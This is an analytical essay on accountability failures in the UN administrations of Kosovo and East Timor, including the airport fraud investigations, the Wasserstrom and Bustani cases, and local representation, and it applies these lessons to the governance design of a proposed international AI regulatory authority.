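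The budget review covered the money that UN members paid for the mission, but UNMIK also controlled Kosovo's airport, railways, electricity, water and telephone companies, which were funded by local revenue and foreign aid. OIOS warned in 2001 that these businesses were barely being audited. Kosovo's first auditor general took up the post only in late 2003, and the airport had no outside audit of its accounts before July 2002.

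Jo Trutschler, a German, worked in this gap as both joint head of UNMIK's public utilities department and chair of the supervisory board of the Kosovo electricity company, KEK. The European Union had given money for importing electricity from Bulgaria, and he moved part of it to a bank account in Gibraltar. OIOS puts the sum at more than 4.3 million dollars, while European Sources Online gives 3.9 million euros.

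OIOS and the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, investigated Trutschler together in 2002. OLAF traced the money, and Gibraltar's attorney general froze the account. German police arrested him that December, in a case run by prosecutors in Bochum, and in June 2003 a German court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. According to OIOS, UNMIK recovered the full amount. The investigators had help from authorities in Gibraltar and Germany, who did not take orders from the Special Representative.

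### The Investigation Task Force

Audits of KEK and four other public enterprises then pointed to a high risk of fraud in all five. In October 2003 Harri Holkeri, then the Special Representative, created the Investigation Task Force, which combined staff from OIOS, OLAF and an UNMIK unit of Italian financial police. It began with Pristina airport. The investigators expected to finish there in six months because the airport was small and supposedly had no archives, but they found hundreds of files and did not finish until June 2005.

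OIOS's *Rapport du Bureau des services de contrôle interne sur les enquêtes* (2006), based on files and more than 50 interviews, reports that the airport made airlines pay landing fees in cash to senior managers and that some airlines had to pay commissions for landing slots. The investigators found evidence that managers, including the director general, took bribes in return for jobs. The deputy director had concealed a 1995 conviction for human trafficking when he applied.

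The task force sent 33 reports on the airport to the Special Representative and referred nine cases to UNMIK's justice department through him. Søren Jessen-Petersen, who by then held the post, accepted 21 of the task force's 74 recommendations. He argued that the events were "historical" and that most of the recommendations he rejected concerned people he did not employ. He took no action over the concealed conviction, citing the wartime circumstances. He also claimed that OIOS had no authority to report the findings to the General Assembly, and cited an opinion by the UN's lawyers. OIOS reported them anyway in March 2006.

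UNMIK replied that the allegations lacked evidence and called the airport a success story, with almost a million passengers a year. Jessen-Petersen had some reason to be cautious, since poor management is not always corruption and prosecutors still had to prove the criminal cases. But he had recently told the Security Council that the fight against corruption had made no notable progress, and some of the managers named in the reports still held their posts.

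*EU Cornered by UN Jurisdiction* (Inter Press Service, 2011) reports that the task force had handled 50 cases by 2008, 37 at the airport and 13 at KEK. Eleven contained evidence of crime and involved more than 60 million euros. The task force passed them to the head of UNMIK for referral to prosecutors, but most of its investigations produced no result. A senior adviser at UNMIK said the task force had too few staff and too little technical knowledge to gather evidence for convictions. A senior OLAF official blamed the short contracts of international officials, some of whom had left Kosovo by the time investigators wanted to question them. The task force also had to report only to the head of UNMIK, who alone could lift immunity, dismiss staff or ask for money back.

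The task force closed when its mandate ended in 2008, the year EULEX took over from UNMIK's police. Its files became classified UN documents, and UNMIK refused to share them with the European Commission, which had paid for much of the work under investigation. Between 2005 and 2008, OLAF ran four investigations of its own into contracts that an EU agency had awarded directly. All four led to repayments and disciplinary measures. In these cases OLAF had a right to the records, because EU rules required contractors to keep them for five years. Four cases are too few for a firm comparison with the task force's work.

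### James Wasserstrom

In late 2003 UNMIK also created an office to coordinate oversight of the public enterprises. Its head, the American James Wasserstrom, reported suspected misconduct to OIOS between February and May 2007. UNMIK had decided in October 2006 to close his office, and his contract was due to end in June 2007.

In May he signed a contract to work for the airport and the telecommunications company, two of the enterprises he oversaw, without asking for advice on whether this was a conflict of interest. His superiors had good reason to question the contract. But officers stopped him at the border on his way back from Greece, took his passport and escorted him home under armed guard. They searched his car and apartment without a proper warrant. UNMIK sealed his office with crime-scene tape and put up his photograph at its headquarters to keep him out.

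Wasserstrom complained to the Ethics Office in June 2007. The office found a credible case of retaliation and sent it to OIOS, which concluded in April 2008 that some of the measures were excessive but not retaliatory. The Ethics Office accepted this conclusion and closed the case. In 2012, Judge Goolam Meeran of the UN Dispute Tribunal upheld Wasserstrom's complaint in *Wasserstrom v. Secretary-General of the United Nations*, finding that the Ethics Office had ignored contradictions between the OIOS report and its annexes.

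In the Tribunal's 2013 judgment on relief, Meeran found it "difficult to envisage a worse case of insensitive, high-handed and arbitrary treatment". He inferred that the searches and the public humiliation were retaliation, but did not find enough evidence that the closure of the office was. Wasserstrom had claimed about $3.1 million. Meeran awarded him $50,000 for distress, plus $15,000 in costs because the Secretary-General had repeatedly refused to hand over the full OIOS report.

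The Secretary-General appealed. In the UN Appeals Tribunal's *Wasserstrom v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2014), two of the three judges held that the Ethics Office only makes recommendations, so staff cannot challenge its conclusions in court. They cancelled the 50,000-dollar award, but all three judges upheld the costs. The majority pointed out that Wasserstrom could have contested the searches and the loss of his job directly, but had never asked for the required internal review. Judge Mary Faherty dissented, because the Ethics Office's finding had ended his complaint and cut him off from every remedy under the whistleblower rules. Her reading fits the facts better, because a refusal of protection has consequences for the person refused even if the office calls its work advisory.

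### What the UN has changed since

The Secretary-General issued new rules on protecting whistleblowers in January 2017 and revised them that November. OIOS and the Ethics Office can now act when they see a risk of reprisal, before any occurs. The rules cover reports about contractors and non-UN peacekeepers as well as UN staff. Contractors and consultants can also claim protection, and an employee whose complaint the Ethics Office rejects can ask for a second review.

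Enquiries to the UN Ethics Office about retaliation rose from 128 in 2021 to 284 in 2025, according to its *Activities of the Ethics Office* (2026). The office completed 49 preliminary reviews and found a credible case in ten of them. It also finished examining ten investigations, some begun in earlier years, and confirmed retaliation in five. Once a case reaches investigation, the administration must show, with strong evidence, that it would have treated the employee the same way if they had not made a report.

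The second review sometimes changes the result. In 2025 the reviewer for Secretariat staff upheld 17 decisions and overturned two. In complaints from other UN bodies, the reviewer overturned four of ten decisions. But the reviewers themselves head UN ethics offices. In 2019 Emma Reilly, who worked for the UN's human rights office, argued that their whole panel had a conflict of interest and asked for her complaint to go outside the UN. The Ethics Office replied that it saw no conflict on its own part, according to the UN Appeals Tribunal's *2025-UNAT-1559* (2025).

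Human Rights Voices' *UN policy still fails to protect whistleblowers* reports that Peter Gallo, a former OIOS investigator, concluded that the January 2017 rules would not have made a real difference in past cases. His conclusion seems too pessimistic about the second review, which Wasserstrom did not have. The Ethics Office has also gained some independence by presenting its annual report directly to the General Assembly, but the Secretary-General still appoints its head, and OIOS still investigates.

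### Hiring from the companies

An AI authority would have more conflicts of interest than the UN, because many of its experts would come from companies it regulates. In 2025 the UN required 5,492 people to declare their finances, and all but seven did. Reviewers found possible conflicts in about three per cent of the declarations and checked roughly one in twenty against outside documents. The proportion with conflicts could be far higher at an AI authority, since AI companies often pay employees partly in shares.

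New staff should declare shares, options, consulting work and promises of future employment before they are appointed, and an ethics adviser should check every declaration against documents. New staff should also sell any shares in AI companies before starting. Some companies restrict such sales, so a staff member who cannot sell should stay out of every decision about that company and its competitors until they can. The declarations of the head, the licensing panel and senior staff should be public. Public disclosure is voluntary at the UN, where 129 of 146 senior officials took part in 2025.

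The two-year limits proposed for inspectors should also apply to people who write standards or decide on licences. They could work for universities, governments or unrelated businesses, but not for a company their decisions had affected. Good engineers might refuse to join on those terms, so the authority should pay anyone the rule keeps out of work. If 30 senior specialists left each year and each received $150,000, the payments would total $4.5 million annually. The rule would still deter some candidates, because a frontier developer can offer far more.

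Wasserstrom's contract shows why the authority needs a simple way to handle outside job offers. An employee should have to ask the ethics adviser before accepting one, and the adviser should answer within two weeks. If the employee has also reported misconduct, nobody named in the report should take part in investigating the job offer. Otherwise managers could use a real but minor conflict of interest to punish the person who accused them.

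### Reporting wrongdoing that involves secrets

Suppose an inspector discovers that the authority's head has hidden a test result to protect a powerful country's developer. The evidence contains trade secrets and perhaps intelligence from that country, so the inspector cannot safely take it to a newspaper. An ethics adviser whom the head appointed is a poor alternative.

The treaty should therefore create a disclosure commissioner outside the authority. The judges who choose the members of the complaints office could also choose the commissioner, who would need staff with security clearance and a secure place to read files. The commissioner could order the authority to keep a threatened employee in their job during an investigation. The treaty should also state that a refusal to protect someone is a decision that the person can appeal to the tribunal, which would close the gap that defeated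 Wasserstrom.

Inspectors on loan face another danger, because their own governments could prosecute them for disclosing state secrets. Members should promise not to prosecute or dismiss anyone for an honest report to the commissioner. Intelligence agencies will reasonably object that every extra reader increases the risk of a leak. The commissioner should therefore read the most sensitive evidence where it is stored, and nobody should copy model weights to support a complaint.

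Staff should also be able to attach a written disagreement to any test report, and member states should receive both. This would have given the OPCW inspectors who doubted the Douma findings a lawful way to reach governments. If the commissioner does not act on an imminent danger within 30 days, an employee should be free to warn the public, but not to publish model weights or instructions for a weapon.

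### Publishing audits by default

The UN has become more open about its audits. In July 2026 OIOS (2026) published a list of audits with the share of recommendations that managers had carried out. The UN mission in Afghanistan, for example, had carried out one of the seven recommendations from a June audit of its public information work. That is little reason for criticism so soon after the audit, but anyone can check the figure again a year later.

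An AI authority's auditors should send each report to the authority's head and publish it 60 days later with the head's reply. The head could ask a tribunal judge to remove dangerous test details or trade secrets, but could not stop publication. Even when most of a report stayed secret, the public would see its title, the number of recommendations and the number carried out. Member states should receive the full text through representatives with security clearance.

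Jessen-Petersen could reject 53 recommendations because he faced no consequences for doing so. At the authority, a recommendation could take effect after 60 days unless the head gave the assembly of member states written reasons for refusing it. The auditors should report possible crimes directly to national prosecutors and to the body that decides on waiving immunity. They should also have access to every fund the authority controls, including the compensation fund, and to national laboratories that test models on its behalf.

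The authority's oversight office needs a protected budget. OIOS (2026), reporting on the year to June 2025, states that the UN's cash shortage prevented some follow-up reviews of its evaluations. These reviews check, three years after an evaluation, whether it has changed anything. An oversight office that cannot afford them may never learn whether managers made the changes they promised.

### Removing the head

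Member states need a way to remove a head of the authority who hides test results or ignores the auditors. But if removal is too easy, a powerful state can use it against a head who is doing the job well. This became an issue at the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, in 2002 under its first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani.

Member states had re-elected Bustani by acclamation in May 2000 for a term ending in May 2005. In February 2002 the United States, a major contributor to the budget, asked him to resign, accusing him of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and damaging staff morale. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have complicated American plans for war. An American motion of no confidence failed in the Executive Council in March, with 17 votes for, 5 against and 18 abstentions.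 The United States then called a special session of all member states, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

Bustani took the case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears staff disputes for many international organisations. Its *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, set the dismissal aside and rejected the OPCW's argument that this was a political decision beyond the tribunal's jurisdiction. The judges reasoned that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, and that members may not end it whenever they choose. Members could end it for grave misconduct, but only after the head had been able to present a defence to an independent body. The tribunal ordered the OPCW to pay Bustani's salary for the rest of his term, less what he had received on leaving, and 50,000 euros for moral injury.

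Bustani had not asked for his job back, and his successor had held it for a year. The ruling compensated him but did little for the organisation's independence. *Casenote*, a commentary on the judgment, points out that the head of an international organisation is more than an employee. Governments can therefore reasonably argue that they must be able to replace a leader they no longer trust. That argument is stronger for an AI authority, whose head might be able to halt a company's work with one signature, but a vague loss of trust is also the easiest accusation for a powerful state to organise against a leader.

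A large majority is not enough protection if the count leaves out abstentions, as the 2002 vote illustrates.

| Votes required for removal | Number needed in 2002 | Would 48 have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes for and against | 28 of 55 | Yes |
| Two-thirds of votes for and against | 37 of 55 | Yes |
| Majority, counting abstentions | 50 of 98 | No |
| Two-thirds, counting abstentions | 66 of 98 | No |

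An AI treaty could give the head a single six-year term and allow removal only for serious misconduct, incapacity or repeated refusal to carry out the tribunal's rulings. A group of member states from several regions would have to bring the charge in writing. The tribunal would hear the head's defence and decide whether the facts were proven. Removal would then need the votes of two-thirds of all members, so absences and abstentions would not make it easier.

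The tribunal could suspend the head with pay during the case if the head might destroy evidence or misuse emergency powers, and a deputy named in advance would take over. The procedure might take months and leave an unpopular head in office, but the assembly could still reject the head's proposals and the tribunal could overturn unlawful orders.

Voting rules cannot stop a rich state from threatening to withhold its money, as Bustani's complaint alleged the United States had done. The authority should keep a reserve large enough to replace its biggest contributor's payments for a year. Any member that withholds its dues during a removal case should lose its vote in that case.

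## Giving the governed a say and keeping their consent

Governments that joined an AI authority would choose its head and could remove one who failed them. People who use AI models and countries outside the treaty would have no such power. The UN faced a similar problem when it governed Kosovo and East Timor. In each territory it convened a council of local leaders within about six weeks, but it still lost much of the public's initial goodwill.

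### Why people accept an authority

People regard an authority as legitimate when they think it has a right to decide, even if it decides against them. They may think so because their government agreed to it. Yugoslavia accepted the UN's presence in Kosovo, and Indonesia agreed to the vote in East Timor, but the people who would live under UN rule were not party to either agreement. When the East Timorese voted, 78.5 per cent chose the path to independence, but they had no vote on whether the UN should govern them first.

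People may also accept an authority because they elected it or take part in its decisions. According to *Post-Colonial Governments of Leading Strings*, Willner-Reid's 2006 thesis on the UN administrations, Vieira de Mello, who headed UNTAET, called government without elections "benevolent despotism". Willner-Reid argues that one would expect an unelected administration to have stronger checks of other kinds, but finds that the opposite happened.

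Fair procedure can win acceptance without elections. In the 1980s the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed Chicago residents about the police and the courts. Their willingness to accept a decision depended more on whether officials had treated them fairly than on whether they had won.

Good results also help keep people's consent, but the gratitude they earn may not last. The Cambodia Daily's *Keeping the Peace and Setting the Rules* describes Jose de Jesus Vaz, a 19-year-old in Dili who had cheered the Australian soldiers when they arrived in September 1999. More than a year later he had no job and was living with a relative because militias had burned his house. He said the UN was running the country without asking its people and that it was "like colonization again".

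### Kosovo's councils and its elected assembly

UNMIK convened the Kosovo Transitional Council on 16 July 1999. Eight of its twelve seats went to Albanians, two to Serbs, one to a Bosniak and one to a Turk. The Special Representative chaired it and did not have to follow its advice. In January 2000 he enlarged it to about three dozen members, including clergy, trade unionists and a newspaper publisher. He also created a smaller council of four UNMIK officials and four local leaders to oversee the administration, but neither council could overrule him.

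In spring 2001 Haekkerup, by then Special Representative, had a working group draft rules for an elected assembly. Chesterman reports that none of the local participants agreed to the final text, and that Haekkerup forced it on them. The Albanian members wanted the text to state that Kosovo's future status would follow "the express will of the people". UNMIK refused, and the preamble listed the people's will as only one of several relevant factors.

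The assembly could legislate on matters such as schools and health. The Special Representative kept control of the police, the judges, customs, monetary policy, foreign relations and public property. He could also set aside the assembly's laws and dissolve it. In May 2002 the assembly passed a resolution on Kosovo's border with Macedonia, and the Special Representative declared it void the same day.

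UNMIK officials told Chesterman they hoped the election campaign would keep Albanians in peaceful politics and give Western governments a sign of progress. Democratic accountability was also a reason, but not the first. A senior OSCE representative predicted that "Elections will buy us three years of stability," but the riots came after 28 months.

The drafters reserved 20 of the 120 seats for minorities, ten of them for Serbs, in addition to any seats those communities won in the ordinary vote. Chesterman expected almost no Serbs to vote in November 2001, but Belgrade encouraged them to take part, and a Serb coalition won 22 seats. Hardly any Serbs voted in the next election, in October 2004, but the ten reserved seats still went to Serb parties. Reserved seats can keep a place for a community that may take part again later, but they do not show that it consents.

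### The riots of March 2004

On 16 March 2004 three Albanian boys drowned in the Ibar river, and local media reported, without proof, that Serbs had chased them into the water. Tension was already high. Serbs had blocked a main road after someone shot a Serb teenager, and Albanian veterans had just marched against UNMIK's arrests of former guerrillas.

Over the next two days crowds attacked Serbs, Roma and Ashkali across Kosovo and burned hundreds of homes and about thirty Orthodox churches and monasteries. The usual count is 19 dead, although Human Rights Watch wrote in 2007 that more than 30 people died. About 4,100 people, mostly Serbs, had to leave their homes. The crowds also attacked UNMIK.

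Ethnic hatred and the false reports explain the choice of victims, and the weak response of the police and the NATO-led force allowed the violence to spread. But many Albanians were angry with the UN as well. From 2002 the UN required Kosovo to meet standards of good government before any discussion of independence. Kai Eide, a Norwegian diplomat whom the Secretary-General sent to study the situation, found that Albanians had come to see the international presence as an obstacle to the independence it had once seemed to promise.

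In October 2005 the Security Council agreed to open talks on Kosovo's status. The violence had helped bring about talks that the elected assembly had no power to start. That is a bad precedent for any institution, because people learn from it that rioting achieves more than voting.

### Status or accountability?

In an April 2007 opinion poll, 24 per cent of people in Kosovo said they were satisfied with UNMIK's work, its lowest rating until then. Human Rights Watch, which had interviewed 30 people there that winter, thought that impatience over independence had undoubtedly contributed, and that UNMIK had also lost legitimacy by failing to accept effective oversight.

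The two causes are hard to separate, because the demonstration at which UN police killed Mon Balaj and Arben Xheladini, two months before the poll, was a protest against a UN envoy's plan for Kosovo's status. Senior UNMIK officials took several days to express regret publicly. Kosovo's own government apologised at once, its interior minister resigned within three days, and its prime minister visited the families. UNMIK did dismiss its police commissioner, one day after the head of the mission had endorsed him.

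UNMIK's ratings were higher in its earlier years, when it was just as free of outside control, so weak oversight alone cannot explain the fall. The delay over independence cannot explain everything either, because most Kosovo Serbs opposed independence and were also dissatisfied. They complained to Human Rights Watch about particular failures, such as the treatment of missing persons' cases and the conduct of the police during the riots. Among Albanians, the unsettled status was probably the larger cause. Because the UN was poorly accountable, they then took individual mistakes as evidence that it did not care what they thought.

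### East Timor's slow move to shared government

East Timor allows a rough comparison because everyone there knew independence was coming. People still complained of exclusion, which suggests that settling the main political question does not remove the need to share power.

| Date | Body | East Timorese members | Who had the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1999 | National Consultative Council | 11 of 15 | Transitional Administrator |
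| July 2000 | Transitional cabinet | 4 of 8 | Transitional Administrator |
| Approved July 2000 | National Council | 33 of 33 | Transitional Administrator |
| September 2001 | Elected assembly and new cabinet | All | Transitional Administrator, until independence |

The first serious dispute was over whether residents should elect the village and sub-district officials who would choose what to rebuild under a World Bank-funded project worth 57 million Australian dollars. Jarat Chopra, the head of UNTAET's office for district administration, wanted elections. According to *UN staff battle over independence policy* (Dodd, 2000), several senior colleagues strongly opposed them, above all Jesudas Bell, the head of territorial administration. Bell's opposition also strained relations with Xanana Gusmão, who led the main Timorese independence movement.

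Chopra resigned on 6 March 2000, four months into a two-year appointment. In his resignation letter he argued that UNTAET should have fixed a date for independence, held early elections, handed over power and then stayed to train officials. He predicted that otherwise it would hold an election in order to leave, and the Timorese would have learned little about running a government.

In *Selfish bureaucrats ruining East Timor, says ex-UN planner* (Riley, 2000), Chopra compared Vieira de Mello to "a pre-constitutional king" who could not control his own organisation. Chopra also accused a few senior officials of putting their careers first. Vieira de Mello replied that it was a shame Chopra had not raised these matters earlier. Chopra said he had tried, but the same officials had intercepted his memos.

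Chopra had lost an internal fight over a policy he had designed, so his account of his colleagues' motives needs caution. The complaint about exclusion has better support. In May the UN's own district administrators protested in a memo about a "clear lack of consultation" (Asia Pacific Solidarity Network, 2000). They wrote that excluding them from policymaking also tended to exclude the concerns of the Timorese they worked with every day.

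UNTAET argued that East Timor had lost its government and much of its skilled workforce, and that central control was the fastest way to rebuild. Handing power to Gusmão's movement would also have favoured one group before anyone had voted. *Building State Failure in East Timor* (Chopra 2002) answers part of this defence, arguing that the UN treated the territory as if it had no political structures of its own, and that UN officials left without passing on the skills whose absence had justified their power.

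In July 2000 UNTAET handed internal administration, infrastructure, the economy and social affairs to Timorese ministers. UNTAET's *Regulation on Transitional Cabinet Approved* (2000) states that UN officials kept finance, justice, the police and political affairs, and that every cabinet member would answer to Vieira de Mello. UNTAET's *Regulation on National Council Approved* (2000) explains that the planned "National Legislative Council" became the National Council to emphasise that the body was consultative.

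### Did sharing power improve the results?

Many people count East Timor as a success. A case study published by PKSOI (2020), the US Army's institute for peacekeeping studies, includes the verdict that it "stands as an undeniable success". In 28 months the country gained security, a police force, and central and district administrations. But conditions were unusually good. Indonesia had withdrawn, a strong international force kept order, and the UN could negotiate with one broad independence movement. Those conditions would also have made it easier to share power early.

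Discontent continued after the reform of July 2000. Vaz complained of colonisation several months later. *East Timor* (Chesterman, 2001) reports that Gusmão resigned in 2001 over the way the constitution was taking shape. Before the election of August 2001, tens of thousands of people attended public hearings on the constitution, but the assembly that wrote it made little use of the results. The election was peaceful. In 2006 fighting between parts of the army and the police drove more than 100,000 people from their homes, and the UN sent in a new mission. Scholars disagree about how far UNTAET was to blame.

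No UN administration shared real power from the start, so nobody can measure what doing so would have achieved. Kosovo had a joint administration six months before East Timor did, and also had an elected assembly. Its results were worse, but its political status was still unresolved, which may explain some of the difference. The record supports only the modest claim that if the problem in East Timor was a lack of experience in government, UNTAET, the UN administration there, should have let Timorese ministers start sooner. They had 22 months in office before independence, and would have had about 29 if they had started with the first council.

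Afghanistan is the usual example of the opposite approach, since after 2001 the UN only advised an Afghan administration. Willner-Reid records the argument that this approach gains early legitimacy but sacrifices durable institutions and human rights. The Afghan government's fall in 2021 seems to support that argument, but it followed a twenty-year war, so it is weak evidence about the UN's choice.

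### Who would be missing from an AI authority

Many states would have had little part in designing an AI authority. A 2024 UN report found that 118 countries, three-fifths of the UN's members, belonged to none of the main international initiatives on AI governance, while only seven, all of them developed, belonged to every one (Global Issues, *International community to lay foundations for urgently needed AI governance*, 2025). Of the 20 countries whose leaders or ministers first signed the September 2026 call for an international institution, eleven were European, two were African and none was Latin American.

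The industry is even more concentrated. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites estimates that American and Chinese companies operate over 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. More than 150 countries have no such data centres. So most members of a worldwide authority would be voting on rules for American and Chinese companies whose models their own citizens use.

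The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every member state a voice, but it meets for two days a year, does not negotiate binding rules and received no new money from the UN's regular budget. Because it can only advise, its position is much like that of Kosovo's Transitional Council, whose advice the UN administration could ignore. The difference is that no AI authority yet exists for the Dialogue to advise.

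China has meanwhile offered these countries another organization to join, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Its founders include ten African and twelve Asian countries but no major Western democracy, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres said at the launch, "Every nation needs a seat at the table."

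For many of these governments, access to AI may matter as much as independence did to Kosovo Albanians. Pakistan, one of the founders, told the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). If an AI authority dealt only with safety, its poorer members might see every safety rule as a way of keeping them behind. Its treaty should put access and safety before the same assembly.

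Wider representation would also improve the authority's evidence. According to allAfrica, the UN's scientific panel on AI found that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Tests in English could miss failures that Kenyan or Jamaican evaluators would quickly find.

### Four ways to give members a voice

Suppose an authority has 100 members, eight of which host companies that train frontier models. The United States has 55 per cent of the members' AI computing power, China has 20 per cent and the other 98 members have 25 per cent. New standards need a two-thirds majority.

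If each state had one vote, 67 of the 92 countries that build no frontier models could adopt a standard even if all eight that do opposed it. The poorest countries would have real influence, but the eight host states would have little reason to join.

If votes followed computing power, the United States could block anything alone and pass anything together with China. Members would also gain votes by building more of the machines that the authority is supposed to control. Capping any country's share of the votes at 20 per cent would remove the American veto. The United States and China together could still block a standard, because the other 98 members would hold 60 per cent of the votes, short of the two-thirds needed to pass it.

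| Method | Existing example | Who gains most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | World Health Organization | Small and poor states | Powerful states may stay away |
| Weighted votes | International Monetary Fund | States that contribute most | Others regard the rules as imposed |
| Seats or separate majorities for particular groups | International Seabed Authority | Groups that would otherwise lose every vote | Disputes over who belongs to which group |
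| Public consultation | Hearings on East Timor's constitution | People without a government that speaks for them | The authority can ignore the answers |

A double majority would suit an AI authority better than either simple rule. A standard would need the votes of two-thirds of all members, including at least five of the eight host states. The 92 other countries could not impose rules on the host states by themselves, and the host states would need the support of at least 59 of them to pass any. The United States and China could not block a standard by themselves, because the other six host states could supply the five votes needed. Governments will argue over which countries count as host states, so the treaty would have to define them by a published measure and review the list every two years. Renewing the mandate and removing the head would still need only two-thirds of all members.

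Reserved seats for groups other than states have a longer record. In the International Labour Organization, each country sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate, who each vote independently. Green Left's *UNTAET to form 'cabinet'* lists reserved seats on East Timor's National Council for parties, each of the 13 districts, and groups such as farmers, trade unions and religious communities. But Vieira de Mello appointed the members, so the people he governed did not choose who represented them.

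An AI authority could have a users' council of perhaps 30 people, chosen by consumer groups, trade unions, hospital associations and similar bodies. The council would not vote on standards, because it would be hard to show that 30 people represented billions, but it could put a subject on the assembly's agenda and delay a non-urgent standard by 60 days. AI companies should have no votes and no seats on the users' council. They should be able to submit evidence, which the authority should publish along with a record of every meeting. Camelli and de Mooij warn that small states may otherwise end up negotiating with firms whose technical advantage has become political influence.

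Public consultation works best when the authority has to answer objections. American agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored an important objection. An AI authority could follow the same procedure, with its tribunal acting as the court. Camelli and de Mooij also suggest regional consultations and open written submissions for the Global Dialogue, which would help people who cannot travel to Geneva or New York. Consultation would also need funding for translation and for experts to help poorer members read the technical files. Providing one expert to each of 60 countries, at 100,000 dollars per expert, would cost six million dollars a year.

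### Would wider representation slow decisions?

The speed of a decision depends more on the voting rule than on the number of voters. A hundred governments can vote as quickly as twenty if no single one can block the result. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) summarises research finding that majority voting produces agreement faster than unanimity. It also describes a survey in which people working at international organisations thought that consensus rules made their organisations worse at solving problems. The note is informal, and its author relied partly on language models, but the finding about unanimity fits common experience.

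In the same survey, respondents rated regional organisations as more legitimate and more effective than global ones, which is a point against a worldwide body. That may be because neighbours agree more easily. A global AI authority would have little of that advantage, since its members would include rivals. Some delay is therefore likely, especially while governments prepare their positions.

Emergency suspensions and temporary changes to a threshold would take effect without waiting for the assembly, so the assembly would delay only general rules. Rushing those rules can also cause problems, as Kouchner's choice of law for Kosovo showed.

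Consultation can also be short. In East Timor, UNTAET held a public hearing on the proposed National Council on 11 July 2000, and the existing council approved the proposal two days later with small changes. Such quick approval could mean that the hearing was a formality. For an AI standard, a reasonable minimum would be 30 days for comments and 15 for a published reply, which would add about six weeks.

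### Would powerful states leave?

A government that cannot control an organisation may refuse to join or may withdraw. Forethought cites the seabed authority as a warning, concluding that the United States stayed out because votes were not weighted. The United States may reject an AI authority whatever the voting rule, as its president told the General Assembly in September that he rejects any "globalist scheme" for AI.

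Voting rules seem to be only part of the reason the United States never joined the seabed authority. They were among its objections in 1982, but a 1994 agreement met most of those objections. It guaranteed the United States a seat on the authority's council if it joined, and allowed a majority in any of four groups of members to block a decision. President Clinton signed the agreement, but the Senate never voted on it. Concessions on voting can remove a government's stated objection without getting it to join.

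Intelsat, an organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, is a more hopeful example. The United States could have built the system alone but wanted other countries to take part. At first, it could pass an important decision with support from members holding only another 12.5 per cent of the votes, falling to 8.5 per cent after 60 days. From 1973, substantive decisions needed two-thirds of the weighted votes. The United States stayed and accepted less control because the network was worth more with more countries in it.

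An AI authority could offer something similar. If its members agreed to recognise a single set of tests, a developer could sell a model in all of their markets after passing once. Access to 100 markets would give companies a strong reason to press their governments to join, and give those governments a reason to stay after losing a vote. The benefit would shrink if large economies stayed outside and kept their own tests.

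Giving powerful states complete control would drive others away. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige its five recognised nuclear powers to accept the inspections it requires of other members, and India has refused to sign it, calling it discriminatory. An AI treaty that let the United States and China veto inspections of their own companies would exempt most of the models that the inspections are for. People who have seats but no power over the question they care about most may stop voting or turn to violence, as some of Kosovo's Serbs and Albanians did.

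The United States and China could reasonably ask for protection against being outvoted on standards, inspectors from several countries, strict secrecy and a right to leave with a year's notice. They should not get a veto over individual cases. If neither accepted inspections on those terms, the other members would do better to limit the authority to standards and incident reports. A licensing power that did not apply in the United States and China would burden smaller developers and exempt most of the largest ones.
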